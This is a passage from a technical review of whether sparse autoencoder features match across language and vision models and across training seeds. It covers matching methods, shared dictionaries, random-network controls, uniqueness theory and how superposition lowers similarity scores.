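The averages depend on the SAE, the text and the size of the models, so 0.681 is not a fixed property of Pythia and Mamba. Changing the architecture lowers the average by a more stable amount, a further 0.03 to 0.06 or so in every row, so architecture seems to matter little once two models come from different training runs. Retraining only the SAE has a larger effect. In every row, the drop from 1 to the last column is larger than the further drop from the last column to the first.

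The result also depends on the direction of the search. Starting from Mamba's features and looking for matches in Pythia gives 0.74. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which are easier to match. When they added RWKV, a third architecture, the averages for pairs that included it ranged from 0.49 to 0.71.

Features with a correlation near 1 usually respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features tend to fall between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two matched features respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Most features below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because a moderate correlation can mean either that a feature has no real counterpart or that its counterpart ranks the examples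 differently.

### Comparing the arrangement of matched features

Lan and colleagues also compared how paired features are arranged in each model. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Pair each feature in a layer of one model with its most correlated feature in a layer of the other.
2. Discard features that respond to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose strongest tokens have none in common, and pairs in which several features share a partner.
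3. Put the directions of the remaining features into two tables, one row per pair, and compare the tables.

For the last step, they used two scores, SVCCA (the version of canonical correlation from the previous section) and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA lists the distance between every pair of features within each model and measures how well the two lists agree in rank.

Lan and colleagues compared matched features from middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found an SVCCA of 0.70 and an RSA of 0.195. Pairing the same features at random gave 0.009 and 0.0004. Features about a single topic sometimes matched more closely. Between two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. But 21 features for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39, which was not significantly different from the shuffled score of 0.17.

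These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filter, typically about 20% of the total. In a comparison of two Llama models, 7% passed and SVCCA was 0.3. Random pairing is a fair baseline for the features that were kept, but it gives no information about the discarded ones.

Lan and colleagues describe SVCCA and RSA as rotation-invariant. SVCCA is also unaffected by unequal stretching among the directions it keeps, so a score of 0.70 doesn't show that the feature spaces differ only by a rotation. RSA is affected by such stretching, and its low score means that the distances between features agree only weakly. This may be partly because most directions in a large dictionary are nearly at right angles to each other, so the distances between them hardly differ and small errors can change their ranking.

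Features that activate similarly don't necessarily have a similar arrangement either. Lan and colleagues note that a set of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA of only 0.03. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing the features that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

Lan and colleagues worded their paper more cautiously when they revised it. In the first version, they wrote in the title that SAEs "reveal universal feature spaces", and in the abstract they reported "significant similarities" as new evidence for universality. In the revision, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, they call the features "weakly universal". They follow earlier work that distinguishes models that share general principles (weak universality) from models that share the same features and circuits (strong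 universality). They add that a notable fraction of features is specific to each SAE, and that they do not claim different SAEs consistently find the same universal features.

The revised wording fits the evidence better. A minority of features in one dictionary have partners in another that respond to similar text, and the directions of the matched features span subspaces that partly correspond. The evidence doesn't support claims that the dictionaries match as a whole or that the matched features have the same geometry.

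### One dictionary for several models

Thasarathan and colleagues introduced Universal SAEs for vision models in 2025. Each model has its own encoder and decoder around a common set of features. At every training step, one randomly chosen model m encodes the inputs, and all the models have to rebuild their own activations from its feature strengths:

loss = Σₙ ‖xₙ − Dₙ(f(x_m))‖²,

where xₙ is the activation row of model n and Dₙ is its decoder. A feature that is useful in only one model does little to reduce this loss, so training favours features that are useful in all of them.

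Ognev and colleagues built their own version of this method for four language models and compared it with SharedSAE. After full training, the Universal SAE explained an average of 76% of the variance in each model's activations, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. When it reconstructed one model's activations from another's feature strengths, it explained 64%. But in a version with half the training, the median feature had a correlation of zero between models when each model encoded the text separately. The features that matched were mainly a core of frequently active ones. Explained variance depends mostly on such features, so it can be high even when most of the dictionary isn't shared.

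SharedSAE is designed to make the models agree when each works alone. Because its four models use different tokenizers, Ognev and colleagues first aligned their tokens by finding stretches of text that end at the same place in all of them. In half of the training steps, the models vote on which 128 features are active. Each model's strengths are scaled to the same total size before the vote, so that no model dominates it. In the other half, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all four. The loss has two main parts:

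loss = average of error(m → m) over all models + average of error(m → n) over all pairs of different models,

where error(m → n) is the relative squared error when model n's decoder uses model m's strengths, rescaled to suit n.

When each model selected features on its own, the median correlation between models was 0.785. Ognev and colleagues also trained separate SAEs and matched their features by correlation afterwards, which gave a median of 0.428. Under SharedSAE, 86% of the features correlated above 0.5, compared with 35% for the separate SAEs.

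The 0.428 is well below the 0.681 for Pythia and Mamba, but the two studies differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on the same text and allowed a feature's match to come from any layer. Ognev and colleagues used models from four families and looked at only one late layer in each. Also, one figure is a mean and the other a median.

*One Adapter Pair per Model*, from August 2026, separates the two tasks that SharedSAE combines. It first builds a common space, with a linear encoder and decoder for each model and two small networks that all the models share. It then trains an SAE on states in that space, keeping 32 active features per input. The first section mentioned an overlap of about 60% between two models' active features. This means that the models share about 24 of their 32 features, out of about 40 that are active in at least one of them. By chance, the overlap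 would be about 0.1%.

### How much agreement the training imposes

Shared selection alone can produce high correlations. Ognev and colleagues also tested SPARC, an earlier joint method trained only with active features selected from all the models together, whereas SharedSAE is also trained with separate selection for each model. SPARC's median correlation was 0.94 under joint selection and zero when features were selected separately for each model. The median was zero for pairs in which both models used many rare features, but 0.74 to 0.77 for pairs that included Gemma, which used far fewer. Therefore, only the correlations under separate selection are informative about agreement between the models.

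In an earlier, smaller experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the second part of SharedSAE's loss, which rewards one model for rebuilding another. The median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and one model's feature strengths explained only 4% of another's variance, down from 60%. This part of the loss therefore accounts for some of the agreement between feature strengths and nearly all of the ability to translate them. Training still influenced the 0.698 correlation, because the models shared their selection during it.

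Ognev and colleagues also tested the dictionary on models that were not used to form it. They trained it on three models, froze it, and fitted a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of held-out model, the correlation was again 0.785, and the shared dictionary explained 98% as much variance as the held-out model's own SAE. This is good evidence that features learned from some models are enough to describe another, but weaker evidence that the fourth model would have yielded the same features, because its encoder was trained to use the features learned from the other three.

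Ognev and colleagues also tested a simpler way of adding the fourth model, Gemma, that requires less training on features. They fitted a linear map from Gemma's activations to Qwen3's and then used Qwen3's existing encoder. The correlation was 0.722, although Gemma kept only 69% of the explained variance. Much of the agreement between features can therefore be obtained from a linear relation between the two models' activations, the kind of match described in the previous section.

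Ognev and colleagues also checked for coincidence by randomly reassigning features among others that were active about as often. The correlation stayed near zero in 100 trials. This rules out chance, but not the possibility that the loss produced the agreement, because features that training forced to match would also pass this check.

Properties that SharedSAE's loss doesn't directly target provide more independent evidence. In an early version of the dictionary, the arrangement of feature directions had an SVCCA of 0.34 between models, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and an RSA of 0.31, compared with zero. A score for how strongly each feature influences a model's output had an average correlation of 0.48 across models. The features are similar in these respects, but considerably less so than in which inputs activate them. Ognev and colleagues describe the agreement in function as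 partial.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* trains different models' states to align before it trains an SAE on them. A contrastive loss places two models' states for the same text closer together than their states for different texts. After this training, the nearest state from another model belongs to the same text in over 99% of cases. An SAE that receives such similar inputs will activate many of the same features, regardless of where the models originally stored them.

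The equally high overlap for the fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, is not independent evidence either. Its encoder had learned to reproduce the average state of the first four models, so its features could not differ much from theirs.

The overlap of 0.6 describes models already known to be linearly related. Before training, the researchers fitted a linear map between each of nine candidate models and a Llama model, and rejected five candidates based on the results. The map identified the matching text at least 98.6% of the time for the four that passed, and at most 4.7% of the time for the others. Failing this screen doesn't prove that a model has different features, however. Gemma-3-4B failed, but the smaller Gemma-3-1B worked well in SharedSAE.

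### Agreement inherited from the text

Even separately trained SAEs can find matching features for a reason unrelated to what the models learned. The models process the same text, in which the same words recur, and even an untrained transformer starts from the same vector each time the word "cat" appears. If later layers preserve that vector well enough, an SAE can find a cat feature in the untrained network.

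Heap, Lawson and colleagues showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that SAEs find interpretable features in networks with random weights. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters by random numbers with the same average and spread. They then trained SAEs on the original and randomised models, had a language model describe a sample of the features, and tested how well the descriptions predicted where each feature was active. In many settings, the original and randomised models had similar scores, especially the larger models. In a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, the scores were close to chance.

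The features differed more than the scores did. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Text may already have a sparse structure that random networks preserve, or random networks may create such structure themselves.

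Each of these scores covers a single dictionary, so they don't measure how well the features of two random networks would match. But they cast doubt on the closest matches between trained models, because the Pythia and Mamba features with correlations near 1 were mostly single-token features, a kind that also appears in random networks. Wang and colleagues' random SAE baseline doesn't address this problem, because it randomises the dictionary and not the model.

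Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a randomised copy that kept the original token vectors. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and only about 1% of the feature pairs passed the filter. If the text alone produced the matches, the two sets of features should have matched well. Lan and colleagues concluded that their method detects structure the model has learned.

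The result points in that direction, but the SAEs in this test were poor. They were trained on 100 million tokens, while the public SAEs in the main Pythia comparison were trained on about 8 billion. When Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on so little text, only 2–4% of pairs passed the filter even if both SAEs came from trained models, so 1% isn't much lower. A trained network may also transform token information in ways that a random one does not, so the two could match poorly even if two random networks would match each other well.

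A better control would compare two models with independently randomised weights and token vectors, on the same scale as in the trained models. The researcher would train the SAEs and match their features exactly as before. Any agreement between the random models must come from the text, the architecture or the method, so only the additional agreement between trained models would be evidence of learning. For a joint dictionary, the control would train it on randomised copies of all the models, which would also show how much agreement its loss can create.

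The comparison should also distinguish features that detect a word from features that depend on its context, because two features can correlate over all tokens while responding to context in opposite ways. Suppose one token in a hundred is "bank", and half of these refer to rivers and half to money. A feature in one model has strength 3 for river banks and 1 for financial ones, while its partner in another model has strengths 1 and 3. Both are zero on all other tokens. The two features correlate at 0.60 over all tokens, but at −1 over the occurrences of "bank" alone.

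Measuring correlation across occurrences of a single word would remove the agreement that comes just from recognising that word. The randomised models would still be needed as a baseline, because random attention heads also mix in information from the surrounding words.

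## Why two dictionaries trained on the same model differ

SAE features can differ between two models because the models differ or because the SAE training runs do. Training two SAEs on one model isolates the second cause. Both SAEs receive the same activation table, so the units, subspace and geometry are identical, and any disagreement between the dictionaries must come from SAE training. The 0.681 that Wang and colleagues found for Pythia and Mamba should therefore be compared with their same-model figure of 0.806, not with 1.

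### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose computed the best one-to-one pairing of features twice, once using the features' encoder directions (their lists of encoder weights) and once using their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

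The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more seeds were added. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. In the first pair of SAEs, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, but its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that another run would produce the same feature.

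Overlap rose with longer training and fell when the dictionary had more features or allowed more of them to be active at once. Very small dictionaries can be highly reproducible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applied a similar test to five SAEs with 15 features each, and 93.3% of the features matched.

### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, scored features individually. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active per token. They then defined

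stability of feature i = share of the other 95 SAEs with a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to dᵢ is at least 0.7.

The average was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the rule ignores encoder directions, and the dictionaries are half as large and were trained on a different model.

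Gerasimov and colleagues tested what each group contributes by setting some features' strengths to zero. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing unstable features still barely changed the explained variance, while removing stable ones reduced it substantially. Next-word prediction showed the same pattern when they put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-2.

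Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often refer to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable features include one for the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones.

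### Different features in the same subspace

The unstable features of one run rarely reappear in another, but the subspaces they span are similar. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features captured about as much of another run's unstable features as they did within a single run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from one run's decoder directions worked about as well on other runs.

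This shared subspace is fairly large. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated its effective dimension, a count that gives little weight to directions the features hardly use, at 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally many stable features. A random 500-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 65% of any direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. The classifier is better evidence that unstable features occupy a particular region.

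An invented example shows how a subspace can recur without its features. Suppose part of a layer's activations fills a three-dimensional space, and two SAEs describe it with these directions:

| Dictionary G | Dictionary H |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |

Each dictionary also contains the opposite of every direction, so that all strengths can be positive. With three active features, either dictionary can rebuild any point in the space exactly. But no feature in G has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in H. Under the 0.7 rule, the dictionaries share no features, even though they span the same subspace.

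Stronger pressure towards sparsity can favour one dictionary over the other. Rebuilding the point (1, 0, 0) takes a total strength of 1 with G and 1.67 with H. If most inputs lie along G's directions, a penalty on total strength or a limit of one active feature favours G. The results from GPT-2 fit this explanation. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%. SAEs with a sparsity penalty had under 1% unstable features, but they explained only 83–86% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main TopK setting.

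Gerasimov and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The features learned for this part of the data still spanned similar subspaces across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment shows the mechanism can produce instability but doesn't establish that it explains every unstable feature in a language model.

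Subspaces can therefore match even when features from the same activation table do not. So finding that only a minority of features match between two models does not by itself show that the models represent different things.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The ambiguity between G and H is not inevitable. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved conditions under which only one sparse dictionary fits the data. They assume that each data point has the form

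z = Ax + noise,

where the columns of A are the m true features and x lists their strengths, at most k of which are nonzero. In its simplest form, the theorem requires the following:

- No two different lists of at most k strengths produce the same point. This is called the spark condition.
- The features occur in varied combinations, so that each feature is the only one common to all the combinations that contain it.
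- The data include enough sufficiently varied examples of each combination.
- The noise and reconstruction errors are small enough.
- The learned dictionary has the right number of features.

Any dictionary that reconstructs the data with at most k features per point must then equal the true dictionary A, up to the order and scale of the features, with an error proportional to the reconstruction error. If the learned dictionary is slightly too large, the theorem still guarantees that it recovers some of the true features.

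The second condition explains how data can single out a direction. Suppose each input combines two features. Inputs with a cat and a car fill one plane, inputs with a cat and a street fill another, and the planes meet only along the cat direction. In the example of G and H, all three features can occur together on every input, so there is only one space and no intersection to identify the directions within it.

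Garfinkle and Hillar give a number of data points that is enough in general:

N = m(k − 1) × C(m, k) + m,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. For 16 features with three active, N is 17,936. For 16,384 features with 64 active, it exceeds 10¹⁸⁶. Far fewer points may be enough in practice, but no SAE training run could meet this bound.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that TopK training nevertheless pushes SAEs towards the conditions for uniqueness. It fixes the number of active features, reduces the reconstruction error and encourages the encoder to recover each feature's strength from the rebuilt activation. If the encoder succeeded, the spark condition would hold. Real SAEs meet these conditions only in part. For example, the main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues left about 11% of the variance unexplained. Paulo and Belrose add that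 the training loss has many local optima, so two runs can settle on different solutions even if the best one is unique.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) identifies two further problems. First, trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. Exactly opposite directions violate the spark condition, because giving both the same strength adds nothing to the rebuilt activation. Second, the usual encoder may be too simple to find the best sparse combination, even for a good dictionary.

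Nelson and colleagues also proved that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable feature strengths. For two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.813, but on a typical input only about 23 of the 40 active features in one SAE had active partners in the other. When they allowed negative strengths, which removes the need for opposite pairs, the similarity rose to 0.873 and the number of shared active features to about 31.

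The wrong dictionary size causes a different kind of disagreement. In artificial data with 80 true features, Song and colleagues found that SAEs with 160 features matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77. Each run found good versions of the true features but filled its spare capacity differently. When the SAEs had 80 features and the data had 800, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

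*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers a more optimistic theory. It proves that if a suitable sparse dictionary describes the activations exactly, a smaller SAE with the right sparsity should recover the features that are most common in its training data. The paper tests this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. These results support the idea that SAEs reproducibly learn a core of common features, though their other features may differ.

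### Does more data make features reproducible?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They used the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of matching features rose steadily for both a standard SAE and a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs:

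| Training tokens | BatchTopK | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on the fewest tokens already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAEs, so reconstruction can be good long before a dictionary's features stabilize.

The experiment varied the amount of data and did not test different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights, so a shared starting point may account for some of the agreement. According to their theorem, two SAEs converge to the same features as data grow only if the training objective has a single best dictionary, up to reordering, and training finds it.

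Gerasimov and colleagues did vary the seed, and trained on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still growing at the end, but more and more slowly.

### Can better training raise the agreement?

Song and colleagues dispute the pessimistic reading of seed dependence. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, and reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched decoder directions. This is compatible with the 42% reported by Paulo and Belrose, because an average includes partial similarity, while the strict rule requires both directions to pass a threshold. Agreement also depended on how often a feature was active, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

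The studies disagree about which SAEs are more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs with a sparsity penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Features that are rarely or never active may explain part of the disagreement, because they lower the average consistency over the whole dictionary, and Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had more of them than their TopK SAEs did.

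A percentage of shared features can also overstate an improvement if its denominator shrinks. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of usable features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active features per input, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features usable. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would bring much of the same benefit.

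Another apparent improvement in agreement came from starting every run with the same dictionary. Archetypal SAEs, introduced in 2025, build each decoder direction from averages of groups of similar data points. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that different runs began with identical dictionaries, so their agreement at the end was no evidence of convergence. When they gave each run a different random start, the average distance between two archetypal dictionaries was still 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

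Gerasimov and colleagues made dictionaries more stable by pooling features from many runs. They removed near duplicates, built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and tuned it briefly on about 2 million tokens. Explained variance was nearly the same as for an ordinary SAE, and a standard score for the quality of feature descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores on two tests of how selectively a concept can be removed fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

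The features in the pool were chosen because they recur, so the pool's stability doesn't show that a single training run would find them. During tuning, some features drifted towards less reproducible directions. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that such directions help reconstruction and are not just noise.

### Using the same-model ceiling

Agreement between two dictionaries trained on the same model is a useful ceiling for agreement between models only if both comparisons use the same matching rule, dictionary size and kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose's 42% can't serve as a ceiling for Wang and colleagues' 0.681, because the 42% is a share of strict matches between feature directions and the 0.681 is an average correlation between activation strengths.

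The ceiling applies to separately trained dictionaries. Joint training or a shared starting point can push agreement above it.

Comparing dictionaries trained on the same model also affects how we interpret a control by Lan and colleagues, who matched a trained Pythia model with a randomised copy and kept only about 1% of feature pairs. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a single GPT-2 model with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. If dictionaries for the same random model don't match each other, a poor match with a trained model's dictionary may reflect their instability as well as the lack of learned structure. Separating the two explanations would require training two dictionaries on the randomised Pythia and measuring how well they match.

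## How packing features into fewer neurons changes the scores

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can contain different features. Two networks can also have the same features but produce activations that match poorly. This can happen when a layer has more features than units, because it has to store them along overlapping directions, and two networks can arrange the overlaps differently.

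### Three features in two units

In an invented example, networks U and V each store three features, for cats, cars and trees, in two units. Both use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), but V swaps the directions for cars and trees. Each photograph contains one feature at strength 1:

| Photograph | U1 | U2 | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
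| a tree | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

The same procedure recovers the features from either network. It takes the dot product of the activations with each of the network's three feature directions, subtracts 0.71, and sets negative results to zero. Only the feature in the photograph gives a positive result, 0.29, and dividing by 0.29 restores its strength of 1.

No linear map turns U's activations into V's. Such a map would have to send (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.71). Since U's activations for the tree are 0.71 times the sum of those for the cat and the car, the map would send them to (1.21, 0.5), but V's activations for the tree are (0, 1).

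The dot products between photographs also differ. In U, the tree has a dot product of 0.71 with both the cat and the car, whose dot product with each other is 0. In V, the car has a dot product of 0.71 with both the tree and the cat, whose dot product with each other is 0. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing the results gives 4. The product of the tables' Frobenius norms is 5, so CKA without centering is 4/5 = 0.8.

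| Measure | Activations | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|
| Best one-to-one correlation | 0.45 | 1 |
| Linear CKA, uncentered | 0.80 | 1 |
| Linear CKA, centered | 0.34 | 1 |
| Linear fit R², uncentered | 0.72 | 1 |

The linear fit is uncentered because centering allows a constant shift, and a linear map with a shift can fit any three points in a plane that don't lie on one line. Adding an empty photograph that leaves every unit at zero prevents this. The centered fit is then 0.49, and the uncentered scores don't change.

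The low scores reflect a real difference between the networks. If feature strengths can vary, U responds to a cat and a car together with (1, 1), the same activations it gives for a single tree of strength 1.41. In V, a cat and a tree together give the same activations as a single strong car. Each network therefore confuses a different pair of features with a single feature, and the two networks have the same features only as long as those features rarely occur together.

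Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a definition of superposition that requires the feature directions to overlap and a single decoder, not necessarily linear, to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. In their smallest example, one unit stores two features along opposite directions. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear decoder never explains more than half of either feature's variance. A poor linear fit therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

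### How the scores fall with compression

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived formulas for how far superposition lowers the usual scores. They write a layer's activations as

y = Az,

where z lists the strengths of n features, y lists the activations of m units, and m is smaller than n. Each column of A is the direction of one feature. Two networks receive the same z but have different tables A_a and A_b. The derivation assumes that the features average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

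The dot product between inputs i and j is then zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where G = AᵀA is the table of dot products between feature directions. With many inputs, the feature strengths average out, leaving

CKA ≈ (sum of G_a × G_b, entry by entry) / (‖G_a‖ × ‖G_b‖).

RSA has the same limit. Liu and colleagues compute it by correlating the two networks' dot products over all pairs of inputs. When two networks share all their features, both scores depend only on how the feature directions overlap. In the example of U and V, each photograph contains one feature, so G is the table of dot products between photographs, and the formula gives 0.8.

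For linear regression from the first network to the second, the result is

R² ≈ 1 − ‖A_b − WA_a‖² / ‖A_b‖², with W = A_bA_aᵀ(A_aA_aᵀ)⁻¹.

Every unit in the second network is a weighted sum of n features. The first network's m units are usually too few to reconstruct that sum completely.

If both networks choose their directions independently and at random from a bell curve, CKA is about m / (m + n + 1) and R² averages m / n. With 1,000 shared features, this gives:

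| Units in each network | Linear CKA | Linear fit R² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the networks have as many units as features and a linear map fits perfectly, but CKA is only 0.50 because random directions are not exactly perpendicular. Some of the loss in CKA therefore comes from the uneven stretching described in earlier sections and would occur even without a shortage of units.

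Liu and colleagues confirmed their formulas in simulations with 1,000 features, of which between 2 and 64 were active at a time. According to the theory of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, a random layer can preserve k active features out of n if it has at least k × ln(n/k) units, up to a constant factor. For 32 active features out of 1,000, that is about 110 units. Two randomly arranged networks of this size would have a CKA of only about 0.10. Linear measures fail here partly because linear decoding needs far more units. Shi, Li and colleagues explain that a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a number of units that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features.

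Compression can also reverse a ranking, so that networks sharing more features get a lower score. Suppose each network stores 1,000 features. If two networks with 300 units each share 700 of them, the same calculation gives a CKA of about 0.16. If they share all 1,000 but one has 100 units instead of 300, CKA is about 0.14. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations where the networks shared between 70% and 100% of their features.

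Random directions are a worst case, so Liu and colleagues also trained pairs of small networks to compress 1,024 features and recover them. Networks trained from different seeds still arranged the features differently, and the linear fit between their activations got worse as compression increased. But as long as the layer was wide enough to recover the features, those recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly.

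Sparse autoencoders that received only the activations did nearly as well. However, they were set up with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, which researchers don't know for real models. Liu and colleagues also scored them with linear regression, which can recombine features, so a high score doesn't show that individual features matched.

### What mixing does to neuron matching

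Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, made a similar argument about matching neurons. Suppose a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, while its best counterpart in another mixes n uncorrelated features equally, including that one. Their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. With more than four, it falls below the 0.5 threshold that Li and colleagues used for their image classifiers.

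Two networks can also match poorly when their neurons mix the same number of features. If one network's neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, each neuron shares only one feature with its best match, and their correlation is 0.5.

To test whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues trained small networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to compress 64 artificial features, each active on 10% of inputs. The weights show directly which features each neuron mixes. When they compared two networks trained from different seeds on the features that both represented, nearly every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

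Longon and colleagues then trained a separate SAE with 64 features on each network and computed the soft matching correlation. With 16 and 32 neurons, the SAE features matched much better than the neurons did. In the largest networks, which represented nearly all 64 features, the score approached 1. With 8 neurons, the SAE features matched worse than the neurons. They suspect this is because the two 8-neuron networks had few features in common. If so, the lower score is reassuring, since SAE features should not match well when the networks share few features.

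### ResNet50 and ViT-B/16

Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison with two real image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They trained each design on ImageNet from different seeds, fitted SAEs to several layers, and computed soft matching scores on 50,000 images.

SAE features usually matched better than neurons. In ResNet50, they scored higher than neurons in a deep layer but lower in an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues show these scores as bars without values, so the sizes of the differences can't be given here.

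Their explanation is that deeper layers represent more complex features, which are active less often and so are easier to store in superposition. An SAE therefore has more superposed features to separate in those layers. Intermediate layers may contain simpler features that the neurons already separate, in which case the SAE mainly adds errors.

This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and it could account for either a rise, as a sign of superposition, or a fall, as a sign of its absence. Testing it would require an independent measure of how much each layer's neurons mix features, because the features of real networks, unlike those of the small artificial ones, aren't known in advance.

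Linear regression also gave a mixed result. One network's SAE features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting SAE features from SAE features worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, except in the artificial networks with 32 neurons. Longon and colleagues suggest that this is because the errors of the two SAEs add up. They argue that neurons score so low in soft matching that even imperfect SAEs can improve the score.

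SAE features also improved predictions of human brain responses to photographs, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16 in the participant Longon and colleagues present as representative. The SAEs were not trained on brain data, so they can't have been fitted to produce this gain. But an SAE has more features than the layer has neurons and computes them nonlinearly, which may help a regression even if those features are not the network's own. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may construct new representations instead of separating existing ones.

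Liu and colleagues compared vision models from the DINO and CLIP families across 630 pairs of layers. In most comparisons, SAE features from one model predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weak evidence for hidden agreement, because they trained the two SAEs jointly, partly to predict the other model's activations.

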